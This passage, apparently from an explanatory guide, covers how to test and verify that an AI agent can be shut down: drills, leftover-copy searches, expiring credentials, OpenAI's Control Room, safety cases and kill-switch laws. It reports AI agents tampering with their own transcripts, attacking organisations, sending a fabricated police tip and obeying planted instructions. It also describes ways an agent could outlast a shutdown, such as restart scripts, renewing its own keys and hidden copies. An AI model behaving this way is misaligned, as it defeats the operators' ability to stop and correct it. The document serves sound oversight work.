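2. The colleague who will check the result issues a refund herself and confirms that it appears in the payment company's records. She also tries each of the agent's credentials from her own machine to make sure they work.
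3. The agent receives 50 refund requests. Staff wait until some refunds have gone through, others are in the queue, both helper agents are busy and a further job is due in an hour.
4. An employee revokes the agent's access, using the account and instructions she would use in an emergency, and notes the time. Nobody tells the agent to stop.
5. The colleague looks for remaining activity without using the agent's control panel or its logs.
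6. She keeps watching until well after the scheduled job was due.

| What to check | Where to look | Sign of an incomplete shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| Queued refunds | The payment company's records | A refund completes after the access ended |
| Helper agents | The model provider's usage records and the courier's platform | A helper makes another request |
| Credentials | Each service that accepts them | The service still accepts one |
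| Outside services | The courier's job list and the email provider's log | A job or message is still waiting to go |
| Restarts | Every cloud account and its bill | A new copy starts |

The second step is needed to interpret the later checks. An empty payment log is evidence that no refunds went out only if a refund would have appeared there. A service might refuse the agent's old key just because the colleague is trying it from an unfamiliar machine, so she needs to know that the same attempt worked before the stop.

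The fourth step tests enforceability. If the employee first sent the agent a message telling it to stop, and it obeyed, the retailer could not tell whether the revocation would have stopped it. The retailer can test the message in a separate run.

TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* recommends relying on logs that the receiving system creates and treating the agent's account of its own actions as only a claim. Its author is an executive at a security company that may gain from this advice, but the July incident supports it, since some of OpenAI's agents had tampered with their own transcripts. ASD's ACSC and its partners similarly recommend running agents where they can't write to the logs.

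A refund in the queue when access ends may be pending, complete or still possible to cancel, a distinction Gulf News makes for payments in general. Suppose the employee revokes access at 14:00. The payment company's records show that four of the ten queued refunds went out, the last at 14:03. The courier's platform shows a helper's final request at 14:20. The shutdown therefore took 20 minutes and let four refunds through.

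The retailer should set the limits for a pass before the test, because almost any result looks acceptable afterwards. Eurasia Review's *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI*, an opinion piece about military systems, proposes that people be able to stop unauthorised actions within the time the mission requires. It also calls for independent records confirming that authority has ended in every delegated process. For the retailer, the limits might be five minutes and $500 of refunds.

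An article in Homeland Security Newswire calls this kind of exercise a stand-down drill, which succeeds only if the agent has both lost access to systems and stopped all activity. An agent might meet only one of these conditions, by sitting idle with working credentials or by continuing to plan after losing them. The article argues that organisations should run the drill on agents working as a team, before giving them any access to real systems.

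A team of agents can fail to shut down in ways that a single agent can't. One agent may take over another's unfinished task, or start a replacement when another stops responding. The number of possible tests also grows quickly, since staff could stop any of 1,023 different groups in a team of ten. The retailer could reasonably start by stopping each agent alone, then the supervising agent alone, then all of them at once. Stopping only the supervisor shows whether the other agents receive the shutdown signal, and stopping all of them shows whether anything outside the team restarts it.

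A copy still differs from the live system. The payment company's test account may cancel queued refunds that its real one would send, and the copy will lack any restart rule that nobody knows about. The copy may also be less isolated than its builders think. According to TechRadar, Anthropic's models attacked real organisations in 2026 after being told they were in an offline simulation, when a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left test machines connected to the live internet. At the retailer, one live payment key left in the copy would turn 50 invented refund requests into real payments.

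### Taking away one part

The operator can next remove one component from the live system and leave the rest running. Software engineers call the systematic version of this chaos engineering. They predict how a service will behave if a part fails, make that part fail on purpose and compare the result with the prediction. Netflix's Chaos Monkey, a well-known tool for this, shuts down randomly chosen servers during working hours, when engineers are there to respond. ASD's ACSC and its partners recommend chaos testing for agents too.

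Engineers usually count these experiments as successes if the service survives, but survival is a warning for an operator who wants to be able to shut the service down. If the retailer kills one copy of its agent and no customer notices, the service is reliable, but the retailer can't shut it down by killing copies one at a time.

Engineers can also use fault injection to test the shutdown mechanism itself. On the copy, they might make the page for revoking credentials unavailable, drop the stop signal to one helper or cut off the monitor, and then order a shutdown. A ten-step shutdown procedure has ten single failures to try, but 45 pairs and 120 sets of three. Steps that share a login service or a network connection are good pairs to start with.

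The fault can also be a piece of text. Tsipursky suggests hiding a malicious instruction in a document that the agent has to summarise. For a shutdown test, the operator could claim in the document that company policy requires the agent to finish all open refunds before it stops. This mainly tests whether the agent complies, but cutting its payment access should work whatever the document contains.

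The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that the three US agencies recommend having both people and AI systems attack the controls before anyone relies on them. The agencies recommend using AI attackers only where actions outside the task couldn't harm critical systems. Otherwise, an AI attacker looking for a way around the retailer's off switch might find one in production and use it.

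Computer departments have long used another test, called the "scream test". Staff switch off an old server with no known owner and wait to see who complains. Disconnecting its network cable is safer, because staff can reconnect the cable in seconds, while an old machine may not start again after being switched off. The retailer could do the same with the helper agent that checks delivery records. Within an hour, it might learn that the warehouse had been using the helper's reports to schedule its vans, which nobody had included on a dependency map.

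If nobody complains during a scream test, the component may have no users, its users may need it only at the end of the month, or someone may have worked around the failure without reporting it. The test is also better at finding what depends on a component than what survives its removal. For example, it won't reveal a waiting program that starts new copies of the agent, because that program generates no complaints.

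These methods put real customers at risk, and the removed component may turn out to be a safeguard, such as a program that limits the agent's spending. Engineers therefore keep the first experiments small and make them quick to undo. For example, the retailer could withdraw the helper for 1% of customers before withdrawing it for everyone. Removing components one at a time can also miss two services that restart each other.

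### Stopping the live system

A full stop tests the real accounts, payment company and staff together. It can expose restart rules that nobody copied into the test environment, and shows how long people need to find the right passwords. SANS asks organisations when they last replaced every credential "for real rather than on paper", and a full stop is a good occasion to do it.

Bourgault warns against switching off an agent to "see what happens", but he is describing a planned retirement, when there is time to find a replacement and warn users. The NCSC is concerned with emergencies, so the two need not conflict. An operator can apply much of Bourgault's care when preparing for an emergency by trying the full stop last, after the list, the copy and the removal of single parts have exposed the easier faults.

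The retailer can also lengthen the stops in stages. The NCSC suggests that organisations first run autonomous agents during office hours, when more people are available to oversee them, and this is sensible for early shutdown drills too. The retailer might begin with ten minutes on a quiet weekday morning, then try an hour, then an afternoon with a full refund queue. Each stop has to be long enough for the slowest restart mechanism anyone can think of to trigger. Before starting, the retailer should decide who may call off the drill and how staff will answer customers during it.

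The main risk is an outage that lasts longer than planned because the agent won't restart or its records are incomplete. To reduce this risk, the retailer can follow Bourgault's advice to deactivate the agent without fully removing it, keeping the agent's prompts, settings and reference material so that it can be restored quickly. But the checker then has to distinguish a backup that stays in storage until someone restores it from a saved copy that a program will start automatically.

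The drill should also cover restarting. According to The Vanguard USA, the October practices call for operators to confirm that monitors, logs, network restrictions and shutdown mechanisms work before they restart agents after an incident. Gulf News says staff should also check unfinished transactions and scheduled work. Without that check, the retailer's restarted agent might issue refunds that the old one had already queued.

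Even a successful full stop shows only that the system could be stopped under that day's conditions. If staff know about the test in advance, it also can't show whether they would have noticed a real problem or agreed to act. Discussing the test beforehand may still reveal how willing managers are to stop the agent. If none will authorise a ten-minute stop on a quiet morning, none is likely to authorise an indefinite one on a busy afternoon in response to an uncertain alarm.

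### Has everything gone?

After the stop, the checker can use the Australian Government's *Decommission* standard as a basic checklist for deciding whether anything remains. It requires agencies to shut down each agent's processes, decommission its data and memory, and remove or repurpose the tools, logs and other resources that belonged to it. However, the October practices call for preserving as much of this material as an incident investigation requires, so staff should copy the logs somewhere safe before they clear anything.

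A checklist doesn't show how much a search missed, but an operator can estimate this with fault seeding. Software testers use this method by adding known faults to a program and counting how many a search finds. A colleague at the retailer could plant 20 harmless leftovers, such as idle processes in various cloud accounts, and keep the list to himself. Suppose the searchers find 18 of the 20 (90%), along with 45 other processes that nobody knew about. If they were equally good at finding the processes that weren't planted, there were about 45 / 0.9 = 50 of them, so about five are still hidden.

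Twenty planted processes give only a rough estimate of the detection rate. Finding 18 of them is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 68% to 99%, so between about one and 21 processes could still be hidden. Even if the searchers had found all 20, the true rate could plausibly be as low as 86%, which would leave about seven hidden.

The estimate also depends on the planted processes being as hard to find as the real ones. Whoever plants them will tend to choose places they know about, and the searchers probably know about those places too. If the searchers find only 60% of the real leftovers, the 45 they found came from a total of 75, and 30 remain. It helps if someone from another team plants the processes and bases some of the hiding places on past incidents. Afterwards, that person has to remove the two planted processes that the searchers missed, so that the drill doesn't leave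 extra processes running.

If planting isn't practical, two people can search separately and compare their lists. Suppose one finds 40 leftovers, the other finds 36, and 30 are on both lists. The second person found 30 of the first person's 40, or three-quarters, which suggests a total of 36 / 0.75 = 48. Together they found 46, so about two are missing. This estimate of what's missing will be too low if both people overlooked the same kinds of places.

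Sometimes the concern is a single copy of the agent that may have survived somewhere. Suppose the engineer thinks there is a 20% chance of this, and that one sweep of the company's systems would find such a copy 70% of the time. Three independent sweeps would all miss it with probability 0.3³, or 2.7%. If none of them finds anything, the chance that a copy remains is

(0.2 × 0.027) / (0.2 × 0.027 + 0.8) ≈ 0.7%.

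But suppose that a tenth of the possible hiding places are ones that no sweep ever covers, such as an account at a supplier. A copy there will survive any number of sweeps. The chance that one remains can therefore never fall below

(0.2 × 0.1) / (0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8) ≈ 2.4%.

| Sweeps that found nothing | Chance a copy remains if sweeps cover everywhere | Chance a copy remains if they never cover a tenth of places |
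|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 7.0% | 8.5% |
| 2 | 2.2% | 4.3% |
| 3 | 0.7% | 3.0% |
| Very many | close to 0 | 2.4% |

The sweeps also have to be independent. If the engineer runs the same script three times and it misses the same things each time, her estimate should stay at about 7%, where it was after the first sweep.

Checking the model provider's usage records can do more than another sweep. A working copy of the agent needs its model's output, so the records might reveal a copy wherever it is running. If this check had a 70% chance of catching a copy anywhere, including the unsearched tenth, a clean result would lower the 3.0% to about 0.9%. The check wouldn't work on an agent that had found another model to use.

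Operators can also set traps. According to The Vanguard USA, the October practices suggest placing "canaries" where an agent would find them only if it had gone outside its limits. At the retailer, a canary could be a fake payment key that no legitimate program uses. Any attempt to use it after the shutdown would show that something is still running.

All these checks take time because a leftover job may be dormant. If a job runs at random times, about once a week on average, there is an 87% chance that it won't run during a given day and about a 5% chance that it won't run for three weeks. An operator might have to watch for a month to catch a job that runs monthly. Outside services also have to keep their logs long enough for the operator to trace what a job did. According to TechRadar, it took 72 days for anyone to detect that one of Anthropic's models had sent a made-up tip to the Philadelphia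 police. If a service deletes its logs after 30 days, nobody could use them to trace an action detected that late.

The retailer can avoid much of the searching by wiping the machines it controls and rebuilding them from a version it trusts. Clubic's *Que faire si l'IA part en vrille ?* reports that the October practices recommend doing this to affected environments after an incident, disabling every credential the agent may have used, and searching for any hidden way back in. But the retailer can't rebuild the courier's platform, and restoring a backup that contains the leftover would bring the leftover back.

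### Permissions that run out

The retailer could also redesign the agent to stop unless something renews its permission. The NCSC recommends giving agents credentials with the shortest workable lifetime. If the agent's payment key lasts an hour, the employee can refuse to renew it, and within the hour the agent can no longer issue refunds. She doesn't need to find every copy of the agent first, because the key stops working for all of them.

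A shorter lifetime ends access sooner but gives more chances for a false stop, in which a renewal fails and a healthy agent loses its access. Suppose one renewal in 10,000 fails:

| Lifetime of the key | Longest wait for access to end | Renewals a year | False stops a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 5 minutes | 105,120 | 10.5 |
| 1 hour | 1 hour | 8,760 | 0.9 |
| 1 day | 1 day | 365 | 0.04 |

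Engineers can reduce the false stops by renewing keys early and retrying after a failure. An hourly key renewed after 30 minutes would then lapse only if the renewal service was down for the remaining 30 minutes. But an outage may last that long, and it could stop every agent in the company at once.

Somebody will automate 8,760 renewals a year, and the automation can undo the design without anyone noticing. As long as a script renews the key every hour, the key is effectively permanent. To stop the agent, the employee has to stop the script, which may have its own restart setting. An agent that can reach the script might even renew its own access.

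An employee who renews the agent's access by hand every morning will probably be approving it without checking by the third month, and the agent will stop when she is on holiday. It may be better to automate the renewal but make it depend on conditions the agent cannot control. For example, the service could refuse a new key if the day's refunds exceed a limit, if the monitor has stopped reporting or if an employee has blocked renewals.

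OpenAI announced a system close to this, called Control Room, on 9 November 2026. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) describes how it works for OpenAI's research. Each job receives an identification number, and whenever the job requests output from a model, the software running the model checks with Control Room that the job still has permission. If someone has ended the job, it gets no more output from any model. The check uses stored answers to handle the number of requests, so a stop can take up to 35 seconds to work. In effect, a job's permission expires within 35 seconds unless Control Room renews it.

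Control Room also "fails closed", meaning every request is refused if it goes down. At 99.9% availability, such a service would stop all the work that depends on it for nearly nine hours a year. At launch this applied only to research on OpenAI's most advanced models, and the rest was due to follow within days, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*. Such outages also give researchers a reason to run models outside the system, and OpenAI continuously checks whether anyone does.

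The 35 seconds begin when someone orders the stop, so they exclude the time people take to decide. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* adds that the job's own process may keep running after it loses access to the model. OpenAI has published no independent tests of Control Room and no figures on how often false alerts have stopped a job. Control Room can enforce a stop without relying on each experiment's code, but if the retailer had an identical system, refunds already in the queue would still go out.

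With any of these designs, each lapse tests what happens when the agent loses its permission. The hourly key in the table would give the retailer about one unplanned test a year. The retailer could create more by refusing a renewal on one random day each month and repeating the drill's checks. A lapse during a wider outage is weaker evidence, because the outage may hide a restart.

These tests can reveal services that still accept expired keys. ASD's ACSC and its partners describe a customer-support agent that keeps relying on permissions checked when it started, although the system should check them at every request. If the retailer's agent can still read customer records two hours after its one-hour key expired, the database is probably checking keys only when the agent logs in.

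## What should a claim of shutdown capability state, and who can check it?

After its drills, the retailer knows far more about stopping its agent than it did during the unrequested refunds. Suppose the payment company asks whether the retailer could stop the agent if it misbehaved again, and a manager replies, "We can shut it down at any time." This is a controllability claim, a statement offered as a reason for trust that someone can stop a given system under given conditions. The payment company can't tell from the reply what the retailer has tested or what result would make the manager withdraw the claim.

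People also mean different things by an off switch. When California's governor, Gavin Newsom, ordered work on an AI "kill switch" in September 2026, he said that the term "means a lot of things, depending on who you talk to", according to The Tribune's *California Governor issues Executive Order to hasten AI safeguards and “kill-switch” framework*. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) uses "Off Switch" for the technical, legal and institutional means of halting dangerous AI development around the world. A company could have a reliable way to shut down its own agent without contributing to that global capability.

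### Rebuilding the claim

The manager probably means the program that answers customers when saying "it". The payment company would also care about the helper agents, the jobs on the courier's platform and the refunds in the queue, so the claim should list them. A company that develops models also has to include the copies on its partners' computers, such as the copies of Fable 5 that Amazon ran.

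A claim that "we can shut down the system" should state the mechanism, whether it relies on the agent's compliance, and what else it depends on, such as a working login service. The claim should also name someone who has the passwords and the authority to shut the system down at any hour.

A claim that an agent can be stopped "at any time" means that a stop can start at any hour and will succeed whatever the agent is doing, but it doesn't specify how long the stop takes. No number of tests can support a claim about every possible state. Fifty-nine tests without a failure support a failure rate of at most 5%, by the zero-failure bound. Running them live at one a month would take almost five years, and the agent would have changed many times by then, so the retailer has to get most of its numbers from testing a copy.

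A rebuilt claim might read:

> The employee on call can stop all activity by our customer-service agent within five minutes of deciding to, at any hour. This covers every copy in our two cloud accounts, both helper agents and any job they have scheduled with the courier. Up to $500 of refunds may go out during those five minutes. To stop the agent, the employee blocks payments, revokes its credentials and sets the number of copies to zero. These steps don't require the agent's cooperation, but they all depend on our login service. In November 2026 we passed all 59 tests on a copy with a full refund queue, and on 24 November we stopped the live system for an hour. This claim expires on 24 December, or sooner if we change the agent's model, tools or permissions. It is false if, after five minutes, any copy is running, any credential works or another refund goes out.

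The manager could have defended the original sentence after almost any failure. If the shutdown took three hours, he could say that the system did shut down. He could blame late refunds on the payment company and call a surviving copy a different system. The rebuilt claim rules out these excuses, so he would have to withdraw it after one failed drill.

It is also more modest, which makes it more useful to the payment company. If the company knew about the five minutes, it could hold the retailer's refunds for that long before sending them, giving the employee time to cancel them.

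### A safety case for shutdown

The payment company might accept the evidence and still doubt that it supports the claim. Engineers in industries such as nuclear power and railways answer this kind of doubt with a safety case, a structured argument from evidence to a safety claim. It splits the main claim into smaller ones and gives the evidence for each, so that a reader can see where the argument would fail. A short one for the retailer could have six steps:

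1. The retailer's list covers everything the agent has running. Evidence: the inventory, the model provider's bill, and a search that found 18 of 20 planted leftovers. *This is the weakest step.*
2. The employee on call can reach a control for everything on the list. Evidence: drills in which each employee on the rota carried out the stop.
3. The controls work whether or not the agent cooperates. Evidence: drills in which nobody told the agent to stop.
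4. They finish within five minutes when the queue is full and the helpers are busy. Evidence: 59 clean tests on a copy.
5. The live system responds as the copy did. Evidence: a comparison of their settings, and one live stop of an hour.
6. Nothing relevant has changed since the tests. Evidence: the log of changes.

The first step is the weakest because most of the other checks also miss anything left off the list. If nobody knows about a program that restarts the agent, no control covers it and the engineers won't have built it into the copy, so all 59 tests would run without it and pass. The live stop could reveal the program, but only if it restarts the agent within the hour.

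The retailer can decide which step to work on next by roughly estimating its confidence in each. Suppose it is 80% sure of the first step and 98% sure of each of the other five. Its confidence that all six hold can be at most 80%, and it falls to 100 − 20 − (5 × 2), or 70%, if no two steps would fail together. Raising one of the stronger steps from 98% to 99.9% leaves the maximum at 80%. Raising the first step to 95% lifts the range to 85–95%, so the engineer should spend her next week searching for unlisted programs instead of running more tests on the copy.

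A safety case can also go wrong because its writers already believe the conclusion. The British Nimrod patrol aircraft had a safety case, but in 2006 one caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The official review, led by Charles Haddon-Cave, found that those involved had widely assumed the aircraft was safe anyway because it had flown successfully for 30 years. After a good year with her agent, the retailer's engineer could likewise write her six steps already assuming that the shutdown will work. A colleague could help by writing the strongest case he can that it will fail.

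### What the laws ask for

A law could require an operator to have an off switch, to test it, or to prove that the test was good enough to rely on. Perez surveyed forty legal and policy instruments on AI from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam, and found that only seven contain binding requirements about stopping a system. None of the forty fully explains how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve or when the system may run again.

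Article 14(4)(e) of the European Union's AI Act requires that the people overseeing a high-risk system, such as one that screens job applicants, be able to interrupt it through a "stop" button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state. "Safe state" at least sets a standard for the result. Article 9 adds a general duty to test high-risk systems against the Act's requirements, including this one, but doesn't specify what a test of a stop button should cover. Perez objects that such provisions rarely settle who may stop a system, when, and who is accountable if nobody acts in time. According to The National Law Review, an amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed these duties to December 2027 for some high-risk systems and August 2028 for others. The retailer's refund agent probably wouldn't count as high-risk.

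Korea's Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization is already law and provides for an "emergency shutdown" of intelligent information services. This provision also describes a mechanism, and a service can have an emergency shutdown procedure that nobody has ever tried.

In the United States, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917) would direct the Department of Homeland Security to make large developers maintain a "technical capability" to stop a model from producing output, cut off its users, suspend particular accounts and shut the system down. It would apply to systems whose development used more than $100 million worth of computing power, at companies that earn at least $500 million a year from them. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the bill in the House of Representatives on 23 July 2026.

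The bill requires companies to be able to shut their systems down but doesn't require anyone to test that ability. If the department ordered a shutdown after a serious incident, the company would have to confirm that it had obeyed, and officials would then verify this through an audit, an inspection or another forensic review. The first official check would therefore come after the incident. The department would also publish voluntary standards for shutting systems down. The bill doesn't define "shut down", and its only deadline for obeying an order is "as soon as practicable".

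One clause gives companies mixed incentives to look for faults. If a company corrects a technical defect within 30 days of discovering it, the defect doesn't count as a violation. An honest company can therefore test its off switch without fearing a fine for what it finds. But the 30-day period never starts for a company that never tests, because it won't discover any defects.

The bill's definition of an incident also excludes anything that happens during "structured testing", so regulators might never hear of a failed shutdown drill. TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) reports that lawmakers cited the attack on Hugging Face in support of the bill. The exclusion might cover even that attack, because OpenAI's agents were taking a test at the time. A court might well decide that an attack on another company falls outside the test, but the bill's wording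 is open to dispute.

The penalties may be too small to deter the largest companies. A company that defies an emergency order would face a fine of up to $20 million a day. Any company that earns more than $7.3 billion a year from a system takes in more than $20 million a day from it, so paying the fine could cost less than obeying. The fine alone wouldn't guarantee compliance, but the government could also go to court, and few companies would want the publicity.

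Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act has the same basic aim. As Kennedy describes it, anyone selling an advanced AI model in the United States would have to give it a kill switch, and the company would decide when to use it. Like the House bill, the bill he describes would require a mechanism. On 16 September 2026 he tried to advance it by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any one senator can block, and Rand Paul objected, according to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). The bill could still go through the ordinary process, but in early October, Perez wrote that Congress had still not enacted any federal regime for stopping AI.

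California has come closest to asking for proof that a kill switch works. The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which Governor Newsom signed on 18 September, directs a state agency to study a requirement that developers of the most powerful models have a kill switch and that an independent organisation verify its efficacy "on an ongoing basis". The order doesn't itself require a switch. The agency had until 16 November to make recommendations, which bind nobody unless legislators act on them. Governor of California's *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order* (2026) presents the experts who would help with this work.

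The order revives parts of SB 1047, a bill that Newsom vetoed two years earlier, according to LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). The bill would have required developers to be able to carry out a "full shutdown". Ongoing verification would go further, because a developer can have a full-shutdown procedure for years without anyone noticing that it has stopped working.

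### Who can check the claim

The independent organisations in the order are covered by another California law, SB 813, which sets up a framework for certifying outside experts to assess AI systems. These experts must have suitable expertise, use credible methods and be independent of the companies they assess. Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* describes the framework as voluntary. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the state has until 1 May to publish the criteria for applicants, so in December 2026 no organisation can yet hold the certificate.

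A verifier first needs access. California officials are to consider placing verifiers inside the developers' offices, where they could watch engineers cut off a model and see whether any requests still get through. But a verifier at the company that makes the retailer's model would not see the retailer's refund queue. Someone else would have to check that, using records that belong to the payment company and the courier, which the retailer can't share without their consent. Perez proposes a duty to maintain the capacity to stop at every site where someone could halt an agent, along with a right for regulators and independent evaluators to see the evidence. Such a right would help most in cases like the retailer's, where several companies each hold part of the evidence.

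Verifiers are harder to keep independent if operators choose and pay them. Suppose 70% of shutdown procedures work. A strict verifier passes 95% of the ones that work and 10% of the ones that don't, so its certificate raises the chance that a procedure works from 70% to about 96%. A lenient verifier passes 99% of the ones that work and 80% of the ones that don't, so its certificate raises the chance only to about 74%. An operator with a faulty procedure therefore has a reason to hire the lenient verifier, or to skip verification if it is voluntary. According to Euro.cz's *Spojené státy chtějí „vypínač“ pro nebezpečnou umělou inteligenci*, a separate proposal in Congress would make independent audits of the most advanced systems mandatory and have the Commerce Department accredit the auditors. Operators could then no longer opt out, but an accredited auditor can still be lenient if its clients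 can replace it. It would be better for the regulator to assign the auditor.

Even a strict verifier can be misled if the operator runs every test at a quiet time, when the shutdown is most likely to work. The operator could also repeat a test until it passes. If a shutdown works half the time, five attempts have a 97% chance of at least one success. The verifier should therefore choose the times and conditions herself, give no warning where possible, and get a list of every test the operator started, including any it abandoned.

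Certificates also go out of date, because a change to the agent or the systems around it can break the shutdown procedure. This is a good reason to prefer California's "ongoing basis" to an annual inspection. But if every small change required a full test by the verifier, operators would put off useful repairs or stop reporting changes. A reasonable compromise is for the operator to run a short automated drill after each change and send the verifier the results. The verifier would repeat the full test every few months and after any change that gives the agent a new tool or account.

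Outsiders may still have to take much of this on trust. Under the House bill, freedom-of-information laws would not cover non-public information that companies submit. This is sensible because a detailed description of an off switch would help anyone who wanted to disable it. But the retailer's payment company needs only the claim, its conditions, the date and result of the last test, the verifier's name and the date the claim lapses. An operator can usually publish all of these safely.

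### Objections to a mandated switch

Some critics worry that an attacker could use the switch to take down every business that relies on the model. The House bill reduces this danger by leaving the controls with each company. Anadolu's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that the bill would give the government neither direct access to developers' servers nor a universal switch. Developers already need to be able to take their own services offline, so requiring them to keep that ability ready adds fewer new weaknesses than a government switch would.

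An attacker might still forge a shutdown order. The company can check the order with the department by a separate route and require two employees to approve the stop, though these steps add some delay. The risk of forgery is another reason to prefer controls that need an employee's credentials over instructions to the model, because a model may obey a fake instruction. Gemini 3.1 Pro often did so in Biyani and colleagues' tests.

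Officials could also misuse the switch. The order that led Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 cited national security, but the government never published it or disclosed a specific finding, according to Perez. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, though only through a process "grounded in technical facts". The House bill would require any order to be proportionate to the incident. A company could ask the department to reconsider within 48 hours and take the case to a federal appeals court within 60 days.

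These protections are fairly weak in the first week. The request wouldn't suspend the order, and if the department didn't answer within five days, the request would count as refused. The smallest company the bill covers would lose nearly $7 million in revenue over those five days. But if a request did suspend the order, a company could keep a dangerous system running just by filing one. Kennedy avoids wrongful government orders by leaving the decision to the company, which loses the most by stopping.

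Paul objected to how far a mandate would reach, asking whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions. He proposed that a bipartisan committee study the risks first. Kennedy replied that another study could delay action further. The House bill partly addresses Paul's objection by exempting nearly everyone except the largest developers. But a clinic's prescription software might run on one of those developers' models, in which case a shutdown order to the developer would also stop the software.

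So the clinic's real problem is disruption, which also worries the businesses TechRepublic writes about. The House bill allows milder measures than a full shutdown, such as slowing a model or disabling one of its capabilities, and would have the department consider the risk to critical infrastructure. A supporter quoted by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu expects developers who can shut down their agents to "ship faster" and win customers in higher-stakes markets. That prediction comes from someone promoting the bill, but a hospital might reasonably prefer a supplier that can show how it would stop a faulty model.

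The bill also lists moving customers to a backup system or an earlier version. This keeps services running but can also prolong the harm, as the return to old code did at Knight Capital. The claim therefore needs a separate entry for the backup, with its own off switch and tests. A clinic that has practised a morning without its prescription software would have less reason to oppose a shutdown, and the developer would have less reason to delay one.
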